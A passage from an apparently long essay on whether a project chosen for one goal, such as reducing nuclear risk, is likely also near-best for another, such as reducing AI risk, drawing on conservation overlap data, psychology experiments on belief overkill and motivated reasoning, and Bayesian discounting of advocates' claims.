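| Twelve local benefits, worldwide | Carbon and moisture | 80% | 38% |
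| Rare plants, Hubei | Carbon | 89% | 49% |
| Carbon, Hubei | Rare plants | 12% | 7% |
| Holding soil and yielding water | Carbon | 82% | 40% |

In every row the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, so these goals clearly go together. The two Hubei rows describe the same overlapping land, but their percentages differ because almost half the province counts as high-carbon and only 7% suits the rare plants. In Hubei, 89% of the best habitat for these plants is also high-carbon land, but only 12% of the high-carbon land is good habitat for them. An advocate of carbon projects could therefore quote the 89% accurately and still mislead people about what those projects do for rare plants.

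These categories are also wide, and none of the maps shows whether the top 1% of land for one goal is in the top 1% for another. If the scores followed a bell curve, the overlaps would imply a correlation of about 0.55 between rare plants and carbon in Hubei, and nearly 0.8 between the local and global benefits. With a thousand options, the best one for one goal would then have about a 26% chance of being in the top 1% for the other in the first case, and about 65% in the second. So a doubled overlap among broadly good places can go with quite different odds at the very top.

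The names of two goals don't reliably show whether the same places serve both. Places that do well on holding soil tend to do badly on yielding water, though both sound like help for a water supply. Only 5.5% of the region is in the top two-fifths for both, compared with the roughly 16% expected if they were unrelated. In *Mapping the planet's critical natural assets*, more than half of the critical land for carbon is also critical for each of the other land or freshwater benefits, except protection from coastal hazards, where the overlap is 36%. The overlap between moisture and coastal protection is only 5%.

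Overlap also varies with the species and places that planners start from. *Conserving Critical Sites for Biodiversity Provides Disproportionate Benefits to People* (2012) reports that result for sites that hold the last population of an endangered species. Its introduction describes earlier comparisons between priorities for species and benefits to people as having mixed results.

### What it costs to choose for both goals

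An option that comes close to the best on both measures may be enough for a funder, even if no option wins on both. Girardello, Santangeli and colleagues (2019), in *Global synergies and trade-offs between multiple dimensions of biodiversity and ecosystem services*, examined how well the best 17% of the world's land, an international target for protected areas, would cover different goals. When they chose the land only for the diversity of its mammals and birds, it covered carbon well, groundwater less well and pollination poorly. When they chose it for all the goals together, pollination coverage tripled and biodiversity coverage hardly fell.

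When many options are nearly as good as the leaders, a planner can swap a place that just made the list for one that just missed it, losing little on one goal and gaining a lot on the other. Having so many close contenders also makes it unlikely that one place will be best for both goals. If a few options were far better than the rest, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, replacing one of them would sacrifice much more. The grid in this study was also coarse, with cells 110 kilometres across, so a cell can score well on two goals because of different spots inside it.

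Another global plan, which ranked land for threatened plants and animals, carbon and clean water together, shows a larger loss. Protecting the top 30% would keep 61% of the carbon and 66% of the clean water and meet conservation targets for 58% of species. Choosing 30% of the land for species alone could meet the targets for 81%. The joint plan needs about half the world's land to do nearly as well for species. Part of the difference from Girardello and colleagues probably comes from what each counts. They averaged coverage, so a small loss of a species' range lowers their result only slightly. The joint plan counts a species that falls just short of its target as a complete miss.

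A trade-off curve shows the highest achievable level of one goal for each level of another. Hegwood, Langendorf and Burgess (2021), in *Why win-wins are rare in complex environmental management*, collected studies that had measured such curves for two goals and found that 77% of the curves bulge outwards. An outward bulge means that a compromise gives up less of each goal. A funder who treats the goals equally gets half of the best possible result on each if the curve is a straight line between the two extremes, but 71% if it is a quarter-circle. The 77% applies only where goals conflict, because an option that was best for both would leave no curve to measure.

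The advantage shrinks as goals are added. When the quarter-circle is extended to three goals, one option can achieve 58% of the best result on each, and with ten goals it can achieve 32%. Hegwood and colleagues prove that this share always falls as the number of goals rises, and that the shape of the curve eventually stops mattering.

They also prove that each added goal, interested group or constraint makes a win-win less likely to exist. They define a win-win as a change that improves at least one outcome and worsens none, which is a much weaker condition than being best for two goals. In *Quantifying the "manager's intuition" about tradeoffs*, the same three researchers give the example of fisheries. A model may show that a country can both raise fishing profits and protect endangered species, but doing so may mean shrinking the fleet and putting people out of work. Managers who know this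 are sceptical of models with only two goals.

Records of actual projects support the managers. In *Creating win-wins from trade-offs?*, Howe, Suich and colleagues (2014) collected real cases of people using ecosystems for human well-being and looked for both trade-offs and joint gains. According to Hegwood and colleagues, reviews of case studies find that win-wins are relatively rare. This is compatible with the maps, because a map shows that a forest is valuable for both carbon and species, while a project also has to deal with whoever was using the forest.

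### Air pollution and climate

Burning fossil fuels causes both air pollution and climate change, but the best project for one may not be the best for the other. A commenter made this point in an online exchange about suspicious convergence, replying to someone who thought that good outcomes tend to cluster. The commenter wrote that replacing coal with gas reduces air pollution about 15-fold but greenhouse gas emissions only about 2-fold. The best option for clean air might be to take the sulphur out of diesel, which does little for the climate. The commenter gave no source for the two ratios, so they are best treated as an illustration.

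On these figures, replacing coal with gas removes 93% of a coal plant's air pollution and half of its carbon emissions. Replacing it with wind removes nearly all of both. If wind costs 1.5 times as much as gas for each unit of coal power replaced, gas removes more air pollution per dollar, but wind removes more carbon. The winners differ whenever wind costs between about 1.07 and 2 times as much as gas.

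Choosing by the wrong goal loses relatively little here, though. At 1.5 times the cost, gas still does 75% as much for the climate per dollar as wind, and wind does 71% as much for clean air as gas. But choosing cleaner diesel for clean air would lose nearly all the climate benefit. Gas and cleaner diesel are both "air pollution projects", so an average over that class would hide this difference.

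The commenter made a similar point about meat substitutes. Substitutes for chicken and beef both reduce animal suffering and emissions, but a funder who wants to reduce animal suffering would probably back substitutes for chicken, since it takes many more chickens than cattle to supply the same amount of meat. A funder concerned with the climate would back substitutes for beef, because cattle cause far more emissions.

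A reader of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* applied Lewis's argument to foreign aid, suggesting that donors might do better to fund growth in one project, even through gas power, and forest protection in another, than to look for aid that serves both. Some of the reader's own figures, however, support joint projects. In a trial in Uganda, paying farmers to keep their forests standing prevented emissions at $0.46 a ton. The reader's example of a good climate project, preventing deforestation in Brazil, costs $13 a ton on average. The comparison is rough, since one figure comes from a single trial and the other is an average. It also omits how much the payments reduced poverty per dollar, so it can't show that they are near-best for both goals. But it does show that a project with two purposes is not necessarily expensive for either.

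### From measured outcomes to catastrophic risks

Published evidence on joint benefits probably exaggerates how common they are. *A systematic review of nature-based solutions for climate action in African cities* (2026) covers projects such as urban green spaces. More than half of its studies (65) report biodiversity gains as well as climate benefits, but most of the evidence that these projects work is qualitative, short-term and reported by the people involved. If researchers look for a second benefit mainly where they expect to find one, the studies will also overrepresent successes.

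Reviewers can add to the problem when they choose which studies to include. *The Effects of Land Management Policies on the Environment and People* (2025), a plan for a review, is limited to studies that measured outcomes for both nature and people. This is sensible for studying trade-offs, but it can't show what share of all land policies help both, because we don't know how policies measured on only one outcome would have scored on the other. The included studies could also understate that share if researchers measure both outcomes mainly where they suspect a conflict.

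Nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the chance of nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, so funders have to rely on judgement. Someone who admires a project may rate it highly for both risks, which would make the ratings more closely correlated than the true effects. Random mistakes in the ratings would weaken the correlation. Without outcomes to check against, a funder can't tell which error is larger.

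Some of the causes behind the measured overlaps also have no obvious counterpart in nuclear and AI risk. A forest holds carbon and shelters species in the same trees, and a coal plant emits soot and carbon dioxide from the same fire. An advocate of nuclear work has to show that something comparable links it to AI risk. Low cost carries over most easily. A very cheap project that did a little for both risks could beat expensive rivals per dollar on both, as the Madagascar meetings did on their two measures, although it might not be able to use much more money equally well.

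Finally, the maps only compare pieces of land with each other. The overlaps may help a climate funder choose which forest to protect, but the best way to reduce emissions might be a clean-energy policy, which the maps don't cover. A correlation measured only among nuclear projects would have the same limit.

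## Judging whether a claimed second benefit comes from motivated reasoning

In a 1976 book on how governments misjudge one another, the political scientist Robert Jervis described a political parallel to the habit of rating a favoured project highly on every goal. One of his examples was the debate over a ban on nuclear weapons tests. People who favoured the ban believed that testing seriously endangered health, would not lead to much better weapons, and caused international tension. Opponents usually believed the reverse on all three points. Yet the health effects of fallout are unrelated to the military value of the tests, so an impartial public should include many people who think testing is both dangerous and useful.

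Jervis called this pattern "belief overkill". In *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009), the psychologist Jonathan Baron explains it as a way of avoiding inner conflict. Once people lean towards an option, they adjust their other beliefs until none counts against it.

Some of the agreement that Jervis noticed would arise without any bias. Suppose that the three beliefs are independent, that half the public holds each one, and that people support the ban if at least two of the three favour it. Each pro-ban belief would then be held by 75% of supporters and 25% of opponents, because the beliefs determined the choice. But only a quarter of each camp would have all three beliefs on its own side. The rest would have mixed views, such as a supporter who thinks that testing is dangerous and raises tension but does improve our weapons. Overkill would leave fewer people with mixed views.

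This can happen without anyone believing anything false. During the same debate, a committee of American scientists concluded that continued testing would add no more radiation hazard than people already faced from other sources, and also that the added radiation would cause many deaths. The committee complained that supporters of testing often stressed the first conclusion and ignored the second, while supporters of a ban did the opposite.

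### Experiments on belief overkill

Baron first looked for overkill in surveys of American voters. In 1972, opposition to abortion was almost uncorrelated with being a Republican (−0.05) or with thinking that the government should leave people to find their own jobs (−0.03). By 2004 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.12. Baron thinks that abortion drew voters to the Republican Party and that they then took on its economic views. But surveys can't rule out other explanations, such as voters following leaders they trusted without any wish to avoid conflict among their beliefs.

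Baron therefore ran an experiment with 171 people shortly after the 2004 election. Each participant compared 36 pairs of imaginary candidates. In each pair, one candidate took the conservative side on a moral issue, such as abortion, and the liberal side on another issue, such as taxes. The other candidate took the opposite positions. Participants chose a candidate and then said which candidate each issue favoured. Someone who judges taxes on their merits should give the same answer about taxes whatever the candidates think of abortion. To test this, Baron predicted each answer from the same person's answers about the other issue on five other pages, so that a habit of clicking the same button twice could not create a link between the answers.

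The effect was small. For each point by which the moral issue favoured a candidate, the rating of the other issue moved 0.094 points in that candidate's favour on a five-point scale. In the other direction, the shift was 0.011 points and barely distinguishable from chance. Participants reversed their usual view of an issue less than 6% of the time, but when they strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals helped that candidate.

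Judged by the party lines of the day, the two issues conflicted on every page, but on average participants reported a conflict on only a third of the pages. They also varied widely, with a quarter reporting a conflict on 7% of pages or fewer and another quarter on at least 56%. Participants who reported less conflict showed more overkill, after Baron controlled for how fast they worked.

Psychologists have found something similar in judgments of technology. People who think a technology is beneficial tend to think it is safe. Yet actual risk and benefit, if they are related at all, tend to rise together, because societies ban or abandon activities that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgments from one overall feeling about the technology. If so, they should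 rely on that feeling more when they have no time to think.

In their first experiment, 54 students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, and about half the students had only five seconds for each rating. The correlation between students' ratings of an item's risk and its benefit averaged −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For nuclear power plants, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.30. The groups were small, and a second comparison, which looked at each student's ratings across all the items, found a difference in the same direction that fell just short of statistical significance.

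Their second experiment is more relevant to convergence because it gave people information about either a technology's risks or its benefits, then measured what they believed about the other. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022). Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a passage about each technology that described either its risks or its benefits as high or low, and rated it again. People who read that a technology was very beneficial now thought it less risky. People who read that it was risky thought it less beneficial, and people who read that it was safe thought it more beneficial. But reading that a technology had low benefits did not make it seem riskier.

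These results suggest how a nuclear project could gain a reputation for reducing AI risk. A grantmaker who has just read strong evidence that the project makes nuclear war less likely may think better of its other effects, even though the evidence isn't about them. This could happen even if the grantmaker has no stake in the project, since Efendic's participants had no evident stake in food preservatives. But the experiment doesn't show that feelings cause the shift. Efendic and colleagues point out that people might be reasoning their way to it, for instance by assuming that a very useful technology would have attracted efforts to make it safe. They also cite one 2019 study that did not find the usual link between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

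Two other experiments connect factual beliefs more closely with what people favour. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto gave people essays arguing that capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't mention its consequences, but readers changed their beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks to match the argument. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak asked people to choose between two job offers and to rate features such as the salary and the commute at several points in the process. The ratings shifted to favour whichever offer a person was coming to prefer, and the shift began before the final choice. Someone can therefore end up with a one-sided list of reasons without setting out to defend a decision.

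Participants in these experiments made quick judgments about matters in which most had little at stake. A professional who spends months comparing grants might be less prone to such errors, or more prone because their career depends on the answer. The experiments give us reason to expect some spillover from one goal to another, but we can't tell from them how large it is among funders.

### Why a wanted conclusion still needs an argument

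Baron describes how a preference can lead someone to look for reasons to support it. Suppose an opponent of abortion likes a candidate who shares her view but wants to raise taxes. To avoid the conflict, she looks for reasons why taxes should rise, and finds some. Her mistake is to treat these reasons as if they came from an impartial search, without allowing for the fact that she looked on only one side.

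In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the research and concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember her past successes more readily than her failures, and come up with a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because every step seems reasonable. She doesn't notice that if she had wanted to believe something else, she would have remembered other facts and might have justified the opposite conclusion.

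This limit is stricter for some subjects than for others. An advocate who wants to believe a charity distributed a million bednets has to give up the belief when the receipts show half that number. No comparable record will ever show whether a nuclear treaty reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an advocate who wants to believe it does can choose among many plausible stories about trust between governments or the habits of officials. When facts constrain a claim so loosely, a plausible argument for it is weak evidence that it is true.

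Bias can also enter through many small choices. A consultant once estimated the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for its developer. The company applied no pressure, but it paid well and provided pleasant trips. About ten years after the work ended, the consultant reread the published analysis and found that nearly every choice slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers hadn't noticed, because each estimate was reasonable taken alone. If an analyst multiplies eight estimates that are each 10% too high, the result is more than twice what it should be. A claim about a second benefit often depends on a similar series of estimates, such as the chance that the project changes a policy and the chance that the policy affects AI.

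Researchers still disagree about much of this. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s showed that every experiment on motivated reasoning then available had another explanation, which was that people's earlier beliefs made the flattering conclusions look plausible. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) find that three basic questions remain open: what triggers motivated reasoning, which mental processes produce it, and how to tell whether a particular biased judgment came from it. The last question is difficult partly because calling a judgment biased requires knowing what an unbiased one would have been.

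One influential view is that people engage in motivated reasoning mainly to protect their sense of who they are. A coffee drinker may resist news that coffee is unhealthy because drinking coffee is part of her identity, not just because she would miss the taste. If that is right, someone who has spent twenty years in arms control is at greater risk than someone who once made a grant in the field. But Hutmacher and colleagues also cite evidence of similar biases in simple learning tasks that have nothing to do with identity, so people with no personal attachment to a cause may still be biased.

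Money is a plainer motive. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire who takes a real interest in the moral foundations of economic policy and becomes convinced that income tax is theft. He would gain enormously if the tax were abolished. An observer can't tell directly whether the arguments or the money convinced him, and a funder who hears a claim about a second benefit has the same problem. But the funder can look for patterns that are more common when the conclusion came before the arguments.

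### Signs that the conclusion came first

The most familiar sign is that an advocate's reasons have changed but the choice has not. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone who had honestly discovered that a project serves both goals would keep it too. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis suggests a sharper test. If animal charities are valuable mainly for their effect on the far future, supporters should favour the ones that do most to change attitudes in the long run, and these will probably not be the ones that spare the most animals now. Yet Lewis observed that people usually recommended the same charities on both grounds. Similarly, a funder who comes to believe that nuclear work matters chiefly because of AI should start to fund a different mix of nuclear projects. If every grant stays the same, the new reason probably didn't influence the decisions.

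Another sign is that the advocate stopped looking as soon as they found a welcome argument. Lewis describes a typical case for giving to poverty charities for the sake of the far future. The advocate points to some long-run benefits of reducing poverty, remarks that direct work on the far future is very speculative, and stops there. But the long-run benefits of reducing poverty are speculative too, so the advocate needs to compare the two kinds of speculation and also give a reason to think that reducing poverty is a better indirect route than helping animals or any other candidate. Lewis could find only one piece of work that attempted such a comparison. An advocate of nuclear work makes the same mistake if they have asked whether it helps with AI but never whether it helps more than the alternatives.

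A related question is what drawbacks the project has as a way to serve the second goal. Nearly all real projects have some. Baron's results on overkill suggest that an advocate who can't name any is more likely to have adjusted their other judgments to fit their support for the project.

One reader of Lewis's essay proposed checking whether the person making the claim seems surprised by it. Someone who had really found that opera is the best thing for human welfare would know how odd this sounds, and would say so. Someone who presents the result as natural may never have noticed how unlikely it was. The test is clever but easy to pass, since any advocate who has heard of it can act surprised.

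The remaining signs concern groups of people. If nearly everyone who thinks nuclear work is near-best for reducing AI risk was already working on nuclear weapons, the belief seems to depend on that prior commitment. Lewis compares this to epidemiology, where researchers look for the cause of an illness by asking who gets it. The order in which people learned about the two goals is even more informative. People who study nuclear risk before AI risk end up with much the same facts as people who study them in the reverse order, so the two groups should reach similar conclusions. If 60% of the first group thought nuclear work near-best for AI risk and only 5% of the second did, the order of learning would be affecting the answer. That result would not show which group was biased, because the nuclear specialists might be clinging to their old cause or the AI specialists might be dismissing a newcomer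 to theirs.

### Explanations other than bias

Oliver could accept that most believers come from the opera world but reply that they are the ones who know about opera. Lewis suggests ways to check this. If insiders have better judgment, they should also do better on related questions whose answers are now known, for example by having foreseen changes in expert opinion. And if the best-informed people keep moving from the opera to malaria charities and few move back, the opera's supporters probably don't have special insight.

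Insider knowledge is a weaker defence of a claim about two goals than of a claim about one. A veteran of arms control knows which treaties governments kept and why. But whether such treaties make an AI catastrophe less likely also depends on how companies develop AI and how governments can supervise them, and the veteran may know less about this than the sceptic does. People who know both fields are best placed to judge, but there may not be many of them.

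Selection can produce the same patterns without anyone reasoning badly. If nuclear work looked promising for reducing AI risk, some people who care about AI risk would move into it for that reason. A later survey would show that most people who believe nuclear work helps with AI risk work on nuclear weapons, even though they held that belief before taking the job. Asking people when and why they joined would help distinguish selection from motivated reasoning, provided they remember accurately.

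Selection can also bias the tests that Lewis recommends. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than the reverse, and that those who moved were often better informed. This is little evidence for the far-future causes, because the same pattern would occur even if the case for them were weak. Global poverty is much better known, so people who end up working on the far future have usually started with global poverty, and only well-informed people are likely to hear of the more obscure cause at all. Similarly, nuclear war was a public concern decades before AI catastrophe was, so older specialists who know both fields will mostly have encountered nuclear weapons first. That leaves few who encountered AI first to compare them with.

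Finally, an advocate may be making the case because somebody asked for it. A reader named Michelle, who was running Giving What We Can when the essay appeared, wrote that people assumed she thought global poverty was the most important cause and expected her to defend it, although she was deeply uncertain. Conference organisers had asked her to speak for poverty on a panel where others would speak for animals and for the survival of humanity. She instead made the case for building the effective altruism movement, and gave a separate talk with the best case against it. Listeners can easily mistake arguing for an assigned position for rationalisation. Michelle also thought it could become rationalisation, because people who always defend the same view may come to believe it more than the others. So it is worth asking advocates whether the view is their own and how often they have had to argue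 for it.

### How far to discount an advocate's claim

Bayes' rule shows how much a claim should change a listener's mind. In its simplest form it uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a funder gives a nuclear project a 5% chance of being in the top 1% of options for reducing AI risk. The project's advocate then says that it is, but would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. The claim multiplies the funder's original odds of 1 to 19 by 90/70, or about 1.3. This raises the probability from 5% to about 6%, so the funder has learned almost nothing.

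Now suppose that an independent evaluator with no stake in the answer reaches the same conclusion, and would do so 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. This finding multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability from 5% to about 30%. The evaluator misses a true benefit more often than the advocate does, but the evaluator's finding is much better evidence because the evaluator rarely reports a false benefit.

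The advocate's rate of false claims therefore matters most, and it can sometimes be estimated by counting. Out of a thousand projects, only ten can be in the top 1%. If the advocates of 700 say that theirs is among them, at least 690 are wrong. Since 990 projects are outside the top 1%, the rate of false claims among their advocates is about 70%. A funder who reads many applications could make a similar estimate by counting how many applicants claim an exceptional benefit for AI risk.

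The table shows the probability that the claim is true after an advocate makes it, if the advocate would make it 90% of the time when it is true. The second column starts from a prior probability of 5%. The third starts from 21%, which was the chance that the best of a thousand options for one goal is also in the top 1% for the other when the correlation between the goals is 0.5.

| Chance of the claim if false | Starting from 5% | Starting from 21% |
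|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 70% | 6% | 25% |
| 50% | 9% | 32% |
| 20% | 19% | 54% |
| 10% | 32% | 71% |

In the top row, the advocate would make the claim just as often whether or not it was true, so it shouldn't change the funder's estimate. In lower rows, the claim provides some evidence, but the funder's initial estimate still matters a great deal. A modest claim can remain likely even after the same discount. If the funder already thought it 80% likely that the project helps at all with AI risk, a claim from the advocate with a 70% false-claim rate would raise this to 84%.

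Often a funder doesn't know whether the advocate is biased. Suppose this person is equally likely to behave like the biased advocate or like the independent evaluator. Biased people make such claims far more often, so hearing the claim is evidence of bias. In this example, it raises the probability that the speaker is biased from 50% to 84%. The correct figure is therefore 10%, which comes from weighting the two answers, 6% and 30%, by the updated probabilities. A simple average would give 18%.

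A second advocate who agrees with the first adds little evidence. If a dozen people with a 70% false-claim rate made the claim independently, they would raise the probability that it is true from 5% to about 50%. But colleagues who share a commitment, read the same papers and talk to one another are not independent, and twelve of them may be worth hardly more than one. The number of arguments can also mislead, because an advocate who keeps looking until she has five good arguments will present five whether the claim is true or false.

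On the other hand, the funder learns a good deal when an advocate declines to make the claim. The advocate in the first example stays silent 10% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Silence therefore divides the odds by three and lowers the probability from 5% to under 2%. If a nuclear specialist with a strong incentive to claim a benefit for AI risk says there is little, the funder should take this seriously.

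These calculations assume that the funder has only the advocate's word. If the advocate also offers a fact that the funder can check, such as a government's decision to copy a nuclear agreement in a rule about AI, the funder can judge the claim by how likely that fact would be if the project had no real benefit. The advocate's bias then matters only because she may have left out facts that count against the claim.

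### When everyone has a motive

In 2021 a researcher within effective altruism argued that motivated reasoning is probably common throughout the movement, because members often start with strong ideological reasons to prefer one answer and most of their projects get little feedback that would expose a mistake. The people who speak up are also unrepresentative. For example, cryptocurrency firms are mostly founded by people who expect its price to rise several times over, so founders' views would be too optimistic on average even if each had reasoned impartially. Similarly, the people who explain why a charity's work matters usually work there.

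The critique predicts that errors will lean in one direction, and that closer study will usually lower an organisation's estimates of its own impact. In one of its examples, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned some of the people whom 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, had counted among its greatest successes. Some of them gave it much less credit than it had given itself. In another, an outside review of ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after disasters such as a nuclear war, estimated noticeably lower cost-effectiveness than the organisation's own analysis. The author called the argument half-baked, admitted looking for examples that fit, and concluded only that the evidence was consistent with widespread bias.

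These estimates would tend to fall on a second look even without any bias, because reviewers tend to examine the projects that look best, and chance has usually inflated their estimates. A better test would recheck a random sample of estimates, including some for projects the organisation had rejected. Honest errors in that sample should be equally likely to be too high or too low, while motivated errors should favour the projects the analysts liked.

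A more basic objection is that anyone can accuse anyone else of bias, as Oliver could accuse Eleanor. AI safety specialists compete with nuclear projects for money and have their own reasons to think that only specialists can help. A reader of Lewis's essay also complained that people who allege bias seldom explain why it should have led to this particular error.

The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Suppose an AI specialist is asked whether a nuclear project is in the top 1% for AI risk, and would say no 95% of the time when it isn't and 80% of the time when it is. A no lowers the probability from 5% to about 4%. If the funder hears both the nuclear advocate and the AI specialist, the probability ends up a little over 5%, almost where it started. The sceptic is still more likely to be right, but only because the starting probability was low, which came from the number of rival projects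 and the correlation between the goals. A funder with good grounds for starting at 50% would stay close to 50% after hearing the same two people. A yes from the AI specialist would be much stronger evidence than a no, because the specialist rarely credits outside projects. On the same assumptions, it would raise the probability from 5% to about 17%.

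## Good reasons to expect one project to serve two goals

When a funder can't count on either the advocate or the sceptic to be impartial, the answer depends mostly on the starting probability that one project serves both goals. An advocate may have good reason to set this well above 5%. The two goals may depend on the same condition, there may be few options, or someone may have looked for a project that serves both. The evidence on the second goal may also be so poor that success on the first is the best available guide to success on the second.

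### One condition behind both goals

A reader of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* half remembered a blog post that defended veganism against Lewis's objection. According to the post, animals are inefficient at producing food because they evolved to avoid being eaten. They spend much of their energy on moving and thinking instead of growing edible flesh, so meat needs more land and water than plant food and causes more emissions. They also suffer on farms because they evolved to avoid predators. If all these drawbacks have the same cause, it is no coincidence that plant foods avoid them.

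The explanation is more credible because it does not cover every possible benefit. The reader noted that the same fact does not imply that vegan diets are healthier or tastier, and that they may be only adequate in both respects. Similarly, an advocate who has found a real shared cause should be able to name goals that the project serves badly.

The advocate also has to show that the shared condition accounts for most of the difference between good and bad projects. Showing that both goals need the condition isn't enough, just as runners' need for oxygen rarely explains who wins a race. Suppose a project's score on each goal is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and the shared part accounts for the same fraction of the variance on both goals. The correlation between the goals then equals that fraction. If the fraction is half, the best of a thousand projects for the first goal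 has a 21% chance of ranking in the top 1% for the second, as we calculated earlier for a correlation of 0.5. For that chance to pass 50%, the shared part has to account for about 70% of the variance.

In *Existential risk as common cause*, Gavin Leech (2018) argues much more broadly that many values depend on human survival. Someone who values only art should want to prevent human extinction, because nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead. The same reasoning applies to justice, friendship, knowledge and most of the more than a hundred values on a list that Leech borrows from Caspar Oesterheld. Leech admits it is unsurprising that the end of the world is bad from many points of view. The argument is interesting only if preventing extinction is the most important thing to do, which requires that extinction be fairly likely fairly soon and that people can do something about it.

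Leech exempts several groups, including egoists, people who think life is bad on the whole, and people who think ethics is about honouring a value in one's own conduct rather than promoting it in the world. A commenter added that the argument also works in reverse, since extinction would end suffering, cruelty and injustice. Leech was 70% confident in the argument and conceded that convergence of this kind is often suspicious.

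Even if Leech is right, the argument shows only that people with different values should share a goal, not which project serves that goal best. That question is still open, and cost estimates in the comments on the essay differ by up to a factor of 500,000. One commenter, relying on a model by Lewis, put the cost of saving a present-day life by reducing extinction risk at $100,000. Another cited estimates of $3 to $1,000 for work on AI, and $0.20 to $400 for work on alternative foods for a global agricultural catastrophe. An art lover and a utilitarian could both accept Leech's argument and still have no reason to think that a given nuclear project is close to the best way to reduce AI risk.

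### Few options, or a broad class of them

One project is much more likely to be the best for two goals when there are few options, and some people have only a few. Lewis allows for personal fit, friction and sunk capital when people keep their old careers. A treaty lawyer in her fifties may have only a handful of jobs available to her that are relevant to either nuclear weapons or AI, and the job that is best for one goal could easily be the best for the other.

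An advocate who relies on there being few options should be able to say what limits them, such as a foundation's charter or a person's qualifications. The limit must also apply to the money or time in question. A donor who is free to give to anything has thousands of options, even if the advocate mentions only three.

A claim about a class of options is also easier to believe than a claim about one of them. A reader raised this objection to Lewis's vegan example. Lewis replied that the more measures there are, the more surprising it is for a minority of diets to keep coming out best.

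Both points are correct, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a class of options contains the best option for one goal. If the class makes up half of all options, it has a 50% chance of also containing the best option for an unrelated goal. If it makes up a tenth, the chance is 10%, which is still a hundred times the chance for a single option out of a thousand. If there are three other goals, all unrelated, the chance that the class contains the best option for every one of them is 12.5% for the larger class and 0.1% for the smaller.

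The reader's further suggestion that two weakly correlated goals have almost the same set of great options is too strong. If scores follow the bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, only about 13% of the options in the top 1% for one goal are in the top 1% for the other. Even at 0.8, the figure is only about 38%.

An advocate who claims that one class of projects contains the best option for each of two causes should say how large the class is. They should also define it before looking at the results, because anyone who already knows the two best projects can define a class that includes both. Such a claim may also not support a joint project. If one kind of nuclear work is best for reducing nuclear risk and another is best for reducing AI risk, both are "nuclear work", but a funder would have to make two grants to support them.

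### A search that had both goals in view

Oliver's claim is suspicious partly because he chose the opera for the sake of the arts and considered human welfare afterwards. Someone who had looked for a project that served both goals would have much better grounds for making the same claim.

A project is more likely to serve two goals well if somebody chose it with both in mind. In the earlier example of a thousand options with a correlation of 0.5 between the goals, the option that scores highest on the first goal averages 1.62 standard deviations above the mean on the second, and has about a 21% chance of being in the top 1% for it. The option with the highest combined score averages 2.81 standard deviations above the mean on both goals. It has about a 79% chance of being in the top 1% for the second goal and roughly a 60% chance of being in the top 1% for both.

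Plant breeders routinely select for several traits at once. They can add up a plant's scores in a weighted index, or set a minimum standard for each trait and discard plants that miss any of them. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* found that the two methods do equally well if breeders choose the best minimum standards, and that the index does better if they are equally strict about every trait. For funders with heavy-tailed options, minimum standards have the advantage of ruling out a project whose large total comes almost entirely from one goal.

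Another reader of Lewis's essay compared his argument to the Tinbergen rule in economics, under which a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. The reader had used this idea to give less priority to crowdfunding at Let's Fund, which was trying both to do research and to move money to effective causes. But the rule is about hitting exact targets, such as chosen rates of inflation and unemployment. A funder who simply wants more of two things can get some of both from one project, though usually less of each than a specialist would provide.

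The best evidence of a joint search is a record from before the choice that lists the candidates, how they scored on each goal and why the others were rejected. It would be especially convincing if it showed that a project that would have done a lot to reduce nuclear risk was rejected because it did nothing about AI. The scores for the second goal also need to be better than guesses, because otherwise the searchers were in effect choosing on the first goal alone.

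### When the first goal is the best guide to the second

In a 2024 online exchange, a critic of Lewis's essay argued that people give it far too much weight. The critic accepted that the best project for one goal is very unlikely to be the best for another. But if good evidence shows that a project is the best for one goal and perhaps among the best for a second, the critic thought it should have a fairly high prior probability of being among the best for a third, related goal. People should use direct evidence on the third goal where it exists, but this prior should count for much more when every option is speculative, as the critic thought was true of all work aimed at the very long term.

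The critic gave two main reasons to expect one project to serve two goals. First, good outcomes cluster. Healthier people make countries richer, richer countries may be more stable and better able to survive disasters, and people who receive generosity tend to pass it on. Second, projects with measurable results get better feedback. Their staff can learn from mistakes, are less prone to groupthink, and are more likely to shut a project down if it isn't working.

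The main reply was that even if projects' benefits for two goals are correlated, the best project for one goal need not be the best for the other, as the earlier comparison of air pollution and climate projects illustrates. The respondent accepted that a funder might sensibly choose a project for both goals together, but argued that a funder who chooses for one goal should not expect to have also found the best project for the other. Someone also disputed one of the critic's examples, the benefit of deworming for education, pointing out that people had considered deworming effective mainly because of its effect on later earnings, presumably through better schooling. If so, the education benefit was part of the original case for deworming, not a surprising extra.

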